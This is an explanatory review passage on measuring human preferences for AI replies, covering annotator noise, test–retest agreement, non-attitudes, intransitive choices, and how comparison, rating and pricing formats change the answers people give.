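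Adaptive methods are especially vulnerable to this problem because they seek out pairs the person finds nearly equal. Suppose a person favours whichever reply comes first, strongly enough to pick it 70% of the time when she has no preference. On a pair where she would otherwise choose the first reply 95% of the time, the same bias raises this only to 98%. A method that concentrates on nearly equal pairs collects the answers this bias affects most. Randomising the order of the replies stops the bias from favouring one of them, but it can't restore the information lost.

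Lee and colleagues (2021) built a set of more realistic respondents for *B-Pref*, a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences. Their artificial teachers compare clips of simulated robots, and a researcher can give them several kinds of flaws:

| Behaviour | How the artificial teacher answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | Follows the Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable amount of noise |
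| Mistakes | Reverses a fixed share of its answers, however clear the difference |
| Short-sightedness | Gives more weight to what happens near the end of a clip |
| Skipping | Declines to answer when both clips show poor behaviour |
| Ties | Calls the clips equal when their rewards are close |

The short-sighted teacher multiplies each step's reward by the discount once for every later step in the clip. With a discount of 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps receive about 65% of the total weight, and the first step receives almost none. The teacher will therefore keep preferring clips in which the robot stumbles early and finishes well, even when the other clip has a higher total reward.

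Mistakes on easy questions can badly distort the results of a method that doesn't allow for them. Suppose one utility function puts A ahead by 7 and another puts B ahead by 7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a single mistaken click on B multiplies the odds in favour of the second function by about 1,100. If the researcher allows for a 10% chance that any answer is reversed, the same click multiplies them by only 9. This allowance also makes each correct answer count for less. The choice between A and B in the table of letters then provides 0.32 bits of information instead of 0.53.

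Researchers still use B-Pref to test robustness, though a passing result can be hard to interpret. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained simulated robots to suit 12 scripted users, using either perfect answers or answers with B-Pref noise. Noise reduced the users' average satisfaction with Kim and Choi's method from 0.51 to 0.39 on one task, but satisfaction rose slightly on the other three. Noise should not make learning easier, so the increases are probably due to chance, as there were only three runs per task. The paper also studies how to train a robot after collecting the answers, so it doesn't test how to choose questions when respondents are flawed.

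### When adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Judging an adaptive method by its own statistics can be misleading, as adaptive comparative judgement in schools illustrates. Examiners compare pairs of pupils' essays, and software pairs essays whose current scores are close. People who run these exercises commonly report a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in the estimated scores that is not due to measurement error. A value near 1 suggests that the essays differ in quality and that the examiners have ranked them precisely.

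*Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley, 2015) used simulated judgments to show that adaptive pairing inflates this coefficient, which could be high even when the judgments were random.

Suppose, for example, that all essays are equally good and every judgment is a coin toss. One essay happens to win three of its first four comparisons against average opponents, then wins four of the next eight. If the later opponents are also average, it has won seven of 12, and the Bradley–Terry model puts it 0.34 above average. With adaptive pairing, the later opponents are essays that had similarly lucky starts. Winning half of those comparisons suggests that the essay is as good as its opponents appear to be, so its score stays at 1.10, the same as after the first four comparisons. The scores of lucky and unlucky essays move apart in this way, and the coefficient counts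 the gap as a real difference in quality.

A Bayesian analysis avoids this error if its prior and noise model are right, because the software chose each pair using only answers that are already in the data. A researcher who is unsure of the prior or noise model can have two separate panels of examiners judge the same essays and check how closely their scores agree. Chance differences from one panel would not reappear in the other.

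## Experiments that ask the same person again

Simulated respondents make whatever errors their programmers choose, so to find out how people err, researchers ask the same person the same question again later. If the replies being compared stay in the same positions on the screen, repetition separates a person's own inconsistency from constant bias and from differences between annotators. Test–retest agreement is the share of questions a person answers the same way both times.

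### Agreement and the accuracy ceiling

Suppose the woman with the tenant's letters picks her favoured reply with probability *p* each time, and her two answers are independent. She picks the favoured reply twice with probability *p*² and the other reply twice with probability (1 − *p*)², so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = ½ (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)).

A person's agreement with herself can be used to estimate *p*, the probability that she chooses the option with higher utility, if *p* is the same for every question and her repeated answers are independent. If she gives the same answer both times on 68% of questions, then *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.68, so *p* is 0.8. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a utility difference of 1.39.

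The same number limits how well any model can predict her answers. A model does best by naming her favoured reply every time, but she picks the other one a fifth of the time, so its accuracy can't exceed 80% in the long run. Her agreement with herself is lower than this ceiling because it is reduced by errors in two answers instead of one.

The ceiling is lower if some questions are harder for her than others. She might be certain about 36% of questions and toss a coin on the other 64%. Her agreement would still be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%, but the best model would now be right only 68% of the time. To see that these are the two extremes, let *d* = 2*p* − 1, which runs from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for certainty. Then

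agreement = ½ (1 + average of *d*²), and

ceiling = ½ (1 + average of *d*).

The average of *d* is at least the average of *d*², because *d* never exceeds 1, and at most its square root.

| Test–retest agreement | Ceiling if she is certain or tosses a coin | Ceiling if all questions are equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 58% | 70% |
| 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 82% | 82% | 90% |

These ceilings apply to single answers. If the researcher asks each question five times and scores the model against the majority answer, a person with *p* = 0.8 picks her favoured reply at least three times on 94% of questions, so a perfect model would score 94%.

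Memory makes people look more consistent than they are. Suppose *p* is 0.8, but on 30% of questions the person remembers their first answer and repeats it. Agreement rises from 68% to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.68 = 78%, and the formula gives a ceiling of 87%. The true ceiling is still 80%, because remembering an answer doesn't make it easier to predict.

The option to declare a tie can have the opposite effect. Suppose she picks A 60% of the time, calls a tie 25% of the time and picks B 15% of the time. The same behaviour produces three different figures:

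| How the researcher counts | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Both answers match exactly, ties included | 44.5% |
| She took a side the first time, and a later tie counts as a change | 51% |
| She took a side both times | 68% |

Only the last figure belongs in the formula. It gives *p* = 0.8, the share of A among the answers in which she states a preference. Using the 51% instead would suggest that she was choosing almost at random.

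### AI replies judged twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat study. Its main experiment tested whether people like an assistant to use details of their lives. The 87 participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. An AI model had written one reply in each pair with access to those details and the other without. Participants answered on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

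| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants were 15.3 percentage points more consistent when they had called a reply much better, as one would expect, but the data don't establish that the difference is real. A real difference would make the strength label an easy way to measure confidence. The gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so a 95% interval runs from 7 points in the opposite direction to 37 points in the expected one. Detecting a gap of this size reliably would take about 150 repeats for each label. Even these figures assume that all 75 comparisons are independent, although each participant supplied seven or eight of them on average.

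The researchers nevertheless relied on the gap when they restricted their reward model to the 291 pairs with a "much better" answer. The model predicted 72.8% of these answers for people it had not seen in training, which the paper describes as approaching the test–retest figure of 73.9%. But that figure is compatible with a ceiling on accuracy of up to 85%, so the model may have considerable room for improvement. The figure rests on only 46 repeats, too few to tell how much.

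Ties add to the uncertainty. In the main dataset, 18% of the judgments were ties, but none of the 75 first answers were, so the repeats left out the pairs that people had found closest. The paper counts a repeat as consistent only if the person preferred the same reply both times, so a tie in the second answer counts as a disagreement. If 18% of the second answers were ties, people reversed their preference on only ten or eleven of the 75 pairs, and about 83% of the second answers that weren't ties matched the first.

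Studies that show people the same AI replies twice seem to be rare, and 75 comparisons can't reveal why people changed their answers. Older experiments in political science, economics and psychology provide better evidence about the reasons.

### Answers without opinions

Some people may have no preference for a survey question to measure. Philip Converse argued this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using a survey that asked the same American voters the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse estimated that about 90% of members of Congress would have taken the same side, but he inferred this from their voting records rather than from repeat interviews.

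The third interview helped rule out gradual changes of mind. If opinions had drifted, answers from two years earlier should have predicted the last interview better than answers from four years earlier. With steady drift, for example, a correlation of 0.6 over two years would fall to 0.36 over four. Converse found that answers from the first interview predicted those in the third about as well as answers from the second did.

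Converse explained this pattern with a "black and white" model, in which some people hold a firm opinion and everyone else answers at random. These random answers later became known as non-attitudes. If 65% of people give the same answer both times, the model implies that 30% have an opinion and 70% toss a coin, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. He estimated that fewer than one in five voters had a real opinion on it. The model fitted other questions somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds.

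This fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because agreement would also be 65% if everyone had an opinion but stated it correctly only 77% of the time. If opinion is evenly divided, each possible sequence of three answers also has the same frequency in this population as in Converse's. The two sequences without a change each occur 23.75% of the time, and the other six each occur 8.75% of the time. A fourth interview would begin to separate the populations, because 38.8% of people in Converse's would give the same answer all four times, compared with 36.1% in the other.

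Converse had other evidence that the questions weren't to blame for unstable answers. He picked out people who had brought up an issue on their own elsewhere in the interview, and their answers to the question on that issue were much more stable. They began to approach the stability of party loyalty, which changed far less than any policy opinion. So the questions could produce consistent answers from people who cared about the issue. But this doesn't prove that the others had no opinion, since people with weak opinions would also waver.

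Non-attitudes make preferences look weaker than they are when fitted with a Bradley–Terry model. If 30% of annotators strongly prefer reply A and the other 70% choose at random, A gets 65% of the answers, and the fitted utility difference is 0.62. A developer would conclude that people mildly prefer A, although everyone with a preference strongly prefers it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators' answers are non-attitudes, meaning answers given without an underlying preference. They test this partly on items repeated within PRISM, a public preference dataset. They expect the problem mainly when annotators judge unfamiliar or value-laden questions, such as whether a reply is politically neutral, and accept that people often have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They also point out that random utility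 models don't distinguish someone who has no preference from someone whose preference varies with legitimate considerations.

Answers with a low repeat rate can still reflect real differences between people, depending on how common the answer is. Laurent, Rungie and colleagues, in *Measuring and modeling the (limited) consistency of free choice attitude questions*, studied yes-or-no questions about brands. On average, consumers who said yes were no more likely to say yes than no when surveyed again. If only 20% of people say yes and everyone answers at random with that probability, just 20% of the yes answers should recur, so a repeat rate of 50% would mean that some people are more inclined to say yes than others.

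### Repeated gambles

When economists ask people the same question again, they mostly use choices between gambles, because they can pay participants according to what they choose. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) asked people to make 100 pairwise choices on each of two occasions, then fitted expected utility theory and several more flexible theories to the answers. For many participants, they could not establish that several of the flexible theories were better than expected utility theory. Noise makes such comparisons difficult, because a choice that contradicts a theory may be a real exception or a mistake.

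In a later experiment, reported in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, Hey found that some participants became more consistent as they repeated the task, while others' answers stayed noisy. A single value of *p* can mislead when a person's consistency changes between answers. If she picks her favoured option 70% of the time at first and 90% of the time later, her two answers agree with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. The formula turns this into a *p* of 78%, which is too high for the first answer and too low for the second.

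Other people deliberately give different answers when a question is repeated. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked participants to choose between the same lotteries several times. In one part of the experiment, other questions separated the repetitions, and participants didn't know that any question would be repeated. In another, participants answered the same question three times in a row and knew in advance that they would. The experimenters then picked one round at random and paid each participant according to her choice in it.

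When repetitions of a question were spread apart, 90% of participants changed their answer to at least one question, compared with 71% when the repetitions came in a row and were announced in advance. On some questions, participants could pay a small fee to have the computer toss a coin to choose between the lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had switched answers during the consecutive repetitions said they had done so deliberately, often to spread their risk.

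Two common explanations of inconsistency don't easily account for people changing their answers when a question is repeated immediately. If answers vary because moods and circumstances change, they should hardly vary within a few seconds. If people make mistakes because they stop thinking too early, they have no reason to start thinking about the question again when they know they have just answered it.

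A desire to hedge would explain why participants choose different lotteries in different rounds. Suppose a participant is unsure how cautious to be. On one view of risk, the first lottery is worth $10 to her and the second $4, and on another view these values are reversed. Each lottery is worth only $4 in the worst case, but a coin toss between them is worth more than $4 on either view. If she wants to avoid the worst case, she will prefer the coin toss, and she can get the same effect by choosing each lottery in some of the rounds.

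Such switching undermines Thurstone's idea that when someone often contradicts their own choices, the options have close utilities. In Agranov and Ortoleva's data, people switched almost only when neither lottery was clearly better, but those weren't always the pairs with the closest expected utilities. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the switching and found that task difficulty and cognitive load didn't explain it. People switched more when the lotteries' most noticeable features conflicted, for example when they differed in their chances of an extreme outcome. A researcher who treats this switching as random error would conclude that the person values the two lotteries almost equally, when the lotteries may be good in different ways.

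It isn't settled whether people switch deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test assumes a person's tastes stay fixed during consecutive repetitions, and that a model in which tastes fluctuate from one choice to the next would also fit the results. Participants weren't paid for accurate answers to the questionnaire, so they may have invented reasons for choices they had made carelessly. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate explanations of why people mix their choices, and attributed most of the mixing to ordinary random choice.

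Annotators usually have less reason to hedge, because their pay doesn't depend on which reply they choose. But the behaviour also occurs outside lotteries. In short follow-up experiments that asked one question three times in a row, 34% of people switched when choosing between earlier and later payments, and 42% when dividing money among participants. An annotator who must choose one reply and recognises a repeated pair might also switch to show that she considers the replies equal. Hiding the repeats among other questions makes this less likely.

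### Circular choices

Repeated questions can also help to test whether a person's preferences form a consistent order. If the woman picks A over B, B over C and C over A, her answers form a circle, but this may be due to random errors rather than her preferences. If her utilities are those fitted to her thirty answers and a researcher asks about each pair once, random errors alone produce a circle 11% of the time. Someone with no preference among the three replies would produce one 25% of the time.

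Counting circles doesn't measure how inconsistent a person is, either. Suppose her choices among 102 items all fit one ranking, except for one reversed pair. The reversal creates one circle if the two items are two places apart in the ranking, and 100 if they are the first and the last.

In a well-known 1969 experiment, the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people to choose between pairs of gambles. He used five gambles and presented each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other questions in between. He treated a person as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time. By this standard, some participants had circular preferences, which violate weak stochastic transitivity.

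Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that even this pattern doesn't prove circular preferences. In their example, a professor proposes two of three meeting places to a student, who picks the closer one. The places are the alumni centre, the library and the coffee shop. The student teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her choice depends on the day. Over many meetings, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a circle, but on any given day she ranks the three places in a consistent order. Pooled annotators can produce a circular majority in the same way.

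Regenwetter and colleagues proposed a test that allows a person's ranking to change between occasions:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

If someone prefers A to B on 90% of occasions and B to C on 90%, she must hold both preferences on at least 80% of them. If her ranking is consistent on each occasion, she also prefers A to C on at least 80%. So if she picks A over C only 70% of the time, no mixture of consistent rankings can explain her choices, although they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. The professor's choices fail Tversky's test but pass this one, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the most this test allows.

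They applied the test to Tversky's data and to results from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, some designed to provoke circular choices. Violations appeared in about 5% of cases, the rate expected from statistical error alone. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, had already explained that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his analysis didn't allow participants to have different true orders. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of his gambling task. The early replications supported him, but more recent research has cast doubt on the evidence.

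Passing the test doesn't prove that preferences are transitive. Someone who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but picks the option she likes less a third of the time, would have exactly the same choice frequencies as the professor and would also pass. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore show that the evidence for circular preferences is weak, but some people may still have them.

A researcher could distinguish these two people by asking about all three pairs in one sitting. If the professor stays in one building throughout, her three answers are never circular. The person with circular preferences gives circular answers in a third of sittings, since (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. The overall frequencies don't show this difference, so the researcher has to record which answers came from the same sitting.

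When each pair of options is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives both people three equal utilities, as if neither cared which option she got. The researcher can solve this for the professor by recording where she taught that day and estimating separate utilities for each building, but no set of utilities would be correct for someone whose preferences are circular at every moment.

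## Experiments that change the form of the question

Researchers ask about the same options in different forms to find biases that repeating one question would not reveal. If the woman with the tenant's letters regularly picks letter A over letter B but rates B higher out of seven, her choices and ratings can't both measure how much she wants each letter.

### Comparing and scoring

The argument for always asking people for scores instead of choices assumes that they compare two things by silently scoring each one. If they do, two scores from 0 to 100 seem to contain more information than a choice between two options, because researchers can work out the choice from the scores but not the scores from the choice.

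Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 workers to one of two versions of a task. Some workers gave a number for every item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. The others saw the items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the larger number. The researchers converted the scores into choices by comparing each worker's answers to consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error.

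Five of the tasks had right answers. Advertising taglines and search results did not, so for these the "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other. Shah and colleagues published the results again in 2015, with some different figures:

| Task | Error when comparing, 2014 | Error when scoring, 2014 | Error when comparing, 2015 | Error when scoring, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
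| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |

Comparing produced fewer errors in every task in the first paper and in six of the seven in the second. People evidently don't compare circles by estimating two areas and subtracting. The evidence is weaker for preferences, since most of these tasks test perception or knowledge. Rating taglines is the closest task to judging an AI assistant's replies, and the later figures for it show no advantage for comparing. Workers disagreed on that task almost as often as if they had chosen at random.

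Scoring tasks also took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as comparison tasks in the 2015 figures, but these times are for whole tasks, and a comparison task may need fewer answers. If each of the ten photographs appeared in just one pair, workers spent 6.2 seconds on each comparison and 7 seconds on each score, so a comparison was only slightly faster.

### How noisy a score has to be

Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee better utilities, because each choice carries less information than a score. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately a researcher can estimate *d* options from *n* answers in each format, if the errors are normal. Score noise is the standard deviation of the error in one score, and comparison noise is the standard deviation of the error in judging one difference. With scores, the average squared error per option is

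*d* × (score noise)² / *n*.

With comparisons, it lies between 0.0008κ and 5/κ² times

*d* × (comparison noise)² / *n*.

Here κ is the product of the probabilities of the two answers for the most lopsided pair the researcher allows for. The numbers of options and answers cancel, so the better format depends only on the two noise levels and on how far apart the options may be. A researcher can therefore measure the noise in a small pilot, using questions with known answers, and then choose a format for the full study.

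The bounds are too loose to settle most cases. For example, if even the most lopsided pair splits 58 to 42, the theorem guarantees an advantage for comparing only when score noise is more than nine times comparison noise, and an advantage for scoring only when score noise is less than 1.4% of comparison noise. The 2015 paper leaves the exact boundary open.

Fisher information gives a more useful answer for large samples of many options with nearly equal utilities. In that case, comparisons are better than scores if comparison noise is less than about 1.13 times score noise. Someone who compares two letters by silently scoring both has comparison noise of 1.41 times score noise, because the errors in the two scores add up. A researcher should ask her for the scores. Someone who finds differences easier to judge than absolute levels may have comparison noise below the 1.13 threshold. The threshold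 falls as the options' utilities move further apart, because a choice with a predictable result gives little information.

Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values in three tasks from the answers of five randomly chosen workers per format. They repeated this 100 times. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings match, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

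| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Kendall's tau, comparing | Kendall's tau, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave better rankings in all three tasks and clearly smaller errors for distances. But a tau of 0.085 means about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order, which matches the scoring error for distances in the 2014 paper. The revised figure of 20% would correspond to a tau of around 0.6. Consecutive questions may have been unusually easy pairs, or the estimates may be based on the data behind the older figure. In either case, the large advantage of comparisons for distances is doubtful.

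### Ratings and choices on the same AI replies

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is an early comparison of ratings and pairwise choices on AI output. People rated individual replies by Alpaca-7B, a small language model, from 1 to 7. In a separate task, people saw the replies in pairs and picked one or called them equal. The researchers converted the ratings into choices and checked whether they matched the choices made in the paired task, then repeated the test with the language model GPT-3.5 as the judge.

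| Result | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats give the same answer | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One format favours a reply and the other gives a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats favour opposite replies | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper's main finding is that the two formats disagree about 60% of the time. Its table implies 59.4% for people, but the introduction gives 58% and attributes the 59.4% to GPT-3.5. In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other didn't. These cases needn't be contradictions, because a person can rate two replies a six and still prefer one of them. The formats favoured opposite replies in 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where neither produced a tie.

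Ordinary disagreement between people may account for much of the rest. In a separate check of choices alone, Bansal and colleagues compared one person's answer with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so ratings agreed with choices about as well as different people's choices agreed with each other. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because a majority is less noisy than a single answer. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would need to have the same people answer twice in each format, then check whether each person's answers agree less across formats than within one.

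Bansal and colleagues attribute the gap partly to people weighing qualities differently when they rate than when they choose, but their evidence is mixed. According to the abstract, people gave denser replies higher ratings and favoured accuracy when choosing. But in an example from the paper, people chose the denser reply, and raters marked it down for being dense.

They then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 Alpaca replies to a request. People judged the selected replies against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate, in percentage points:

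| How people evaluated the replies | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| By rating | 5.0 | 4.3 |

The paper concludes that each evaluation method favours the reward model trained in the same format. The first row supports this, but the difference in the second row is negligible. Even if people judged all 553 test requests, each win rate would have a standard error of about two points. Still, a developer who evaluated by choice would think that training on choices doubled the improvement, while one who evaluated by rating would see no benefit from it.

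Formats can agree much better when the same people use both in one sitting. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators first rated two replies from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then said which they preferred and how strongly. The preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. This correlation is probably higher than it would be in the raw answers, because the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs on which even these differed widely. Annotators may also have chosen the reply they had just rated higher to be consistent. Even so, they preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, which supports the view that many ties come from a coarse scale.

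Direct replications of Bansal and colleagues' experiment with people seem scarce. In a related study with AI judges, *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open language models judge pairs of replies, then made the losing reply more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The models switched to the rewritten reply in about 35% of cases when comparing the two replies, but in only 9% when scoring each reply alone.

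A low rate of switching doesn't prove that scoring is more accurate, because a judge that gives every reply the same score never switches. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues wrote pairs of replies that followed their instructions equally well and differed only in style. Judges gave both replies the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly. Ignoring style was correct here, but scoring could also miss small differences that matter. People may also react differently from language models.

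### Reversals between prices and choices

Older experiments show that a format can reverse preferences in a consistent direction, which random error doesn't easily explain. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of gambles such as these:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
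| Risky | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

Later, participants named the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. Of the 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the risky gamble in every pair from which they had chosen the safe one. The opposite reversal was much rarer. If people valued the gambles about equally and made only random errors, both reversals should have been about equally common.

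The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money. People start from the $16 and adjust downwards for the risk, but not far enough. When they choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning. If so, people aren't simply reporting a stored utility in either case, because the form of the question affects how they weigh the amounts against the chance of winning.

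### Seeing options alone or together

Christopher Hsee, another psychologist, showed in 1996 that seeing two options side by side can have a similar effect even when people give the same kind of answer. He asked participants how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

| How participants saw the dictionaries | Average offer for 10,000 entries, like new | Average offer for 20,000 entries, torn cover |
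|---|---|---|
| One dictionary alone | $24 | $20 |
| Both together | $19 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone can see that a cover is torn. The number of entries influenced participants' offers only when they could compare two dictionaries. Similarly, a reader may not notice that a letter to a landlord omits the relevant regulation until she sees another letter that cites it.

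Comparing options helps people judge important qualities that are hard to assess in isolation. It also makes trivial differences easier to see, which may be why Tripathi and colleagues' judges were swayed by a more assertive tone. The better format therefore depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Someone using an assistant usually sees one reply, so a separate rating may better predict how satisfied she will be. A comparison may better predict which reply she would want if she knew the alternatives.

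### Position on the screen

In an experiment published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The stockings were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position. Asking annotators to explain their choices would therefore not reliably expose position bias.

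An uneven split between the first and second options is weak evidence of order bias unless the options are identical. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured whichever reply they read last, or stronger AI models may have written more of the second replies. Showing the same pairs in both orders would distinguish the two explanations.

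Randomising the order stops position from favouring one reply on average, but makes preferences look weaker. Suppose a rater would pick A over B 80% of the time without position bias, but her bias makes her pick the first of two equally good replies 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she picks A 90% of the time when it comes first and 63% when it comes second. The average is 77%, which implies a utility difference of 1.19 instead of 1.39. A researcher who only shuffles the replies will therefore rank them correctly but underestimate the difference between them. Recording the order as well lets the researcher include position in the model and recover the full difference.

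Wording matters as well as position: Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators often give very different scores to similar prompts in existing datasets.

### Different uses of the same scale

People can also mean different things by the same rating. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues analysed surveys that asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say, although China had no competitive national elections and Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had governed for seven decades.

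Every respondent also used the same scale to rate anchors, which were short descriptions of imaginary people with more or less political influence. When the researchers compared each respondent's self-rating with that person's ratings of the anchors, the order of the two countries reversed. The correction works if everyone understands the descriptions in the same way and applies the same standard to the imaginary people as to themselves. Researchers can't take this for granted, particularly across languages.

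For AI replies, the simplest anchors are a few replies that every annotator rates. These shared ratings let the graded response model correct for an annotator's leniency and, if she rates enough replies, for a reluctance to use the ends of the scale. The model's person-specific thresholds can't correct reversals like those in the dictionary experiment, because they stretch or compress a person's scale without changing the order in which she rated two replies.

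### Methods from health research

Health economists have long needed cardinal utilities, because they have to compare a treatment that slightly helps many patients with one that greatly helps a few. They usually set full health at 1 and death at 0, which fixes the zero and unit of the utility scale that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined.

| Format | What the respondent decides | How researchers get a utility |
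|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Whether to live in a health state for certain or accept a probability *p* of full health and otherwise death | *p* at the point of indifference |
| Time trade-off | Whether to live ten years in the state or *x* years in full health | *x*/10 at the point of indifference |
| Discrete choice | Which of two health states or lives is better | A random utility model, plus an anchor at death |
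| Best–worst scaling | Which item in a set is best and which is worst | A best–worst model, plus an anchor at death |

The first two formats give cardinal answers directly, but each adds a distortion. The standard gamble assumes that people treat probabilities as expected utility theory requires. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that people treat a 90% chance of a gain as if it were only about 71%. Someone who does this, and whose true utility for a health state is 0.71, would demand a 90% chance of full health, and the researcher would record a utility of 0.9.

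The time trade-off involves no risk, but it assumes that people value each year equally. Suppose a woman's true utility for a state of health is 0.8 and she discounts the future at 5% a year. She would accept about 7.6 years of full health in place of ten years in that state, so the researcher would record a utility of 0.76. These two distortions push in opposite directions, which helps explain why standard gambles usually give higher utilities than time trade-offs. Han Bleichrodt showed in 2002 that other influences, such as a strong dislike of losses, complicate the pattern.

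Nobody can check either number against a person's true utility, so researchers look at what the numbers predict. In 1997, Bleichrodt and Magnus Johannesson compared how well different formats predicted people's direct rankings of health profiles, and the time trade-off did best. This result is a reason to prefer the time trade-off, though direct rankings can be biased too.

Discrete choice questions don't require people to find an exact point of indifference, and researchers can easily collect the answers online. By themselves, these answers give utilities with no meaningful zero. Researchers can address this by including length of life in each option, then using the fitted model to estimate how many years of life people would give up to avoid a health problem. But this again requires the assumption about how people value future years. Utilities from best–worst questions also lack a meaningful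 zero, and picking the best option may involve a different kind of judgment from picking the worst.

Researchers can also combine formats. For a set of English health utilities published in 2018, nearly a thousand people each completed ten time trade-offs and seven discrete choices, and researchers fitted one model to both sets of answers. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, advised against using the results after reviewers questioned the quality of the data. Combining formats can offset the biases of each, but it doesn't correct for careless answers.

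### Prices for better replies

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use money as the cardinal scale for AI replies. An annotator says how much she would pay to replace one reply with a better one. Five annotators gave these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that this took them about 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better reply.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers need such data because assistants face tradeoffs between prompts. Suppose one version of an assistant fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, while another makes two small improvements in style worth 0.2 each. The second version wins two of three comparisons, but the first is much better overall. They prove that no training method can always pick the best version if it uses only data on which reply won. Knowing how often people chose each reply wouldn't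 help either, since they can reject a trivial spelling mistake as consistently as a dangerous error.

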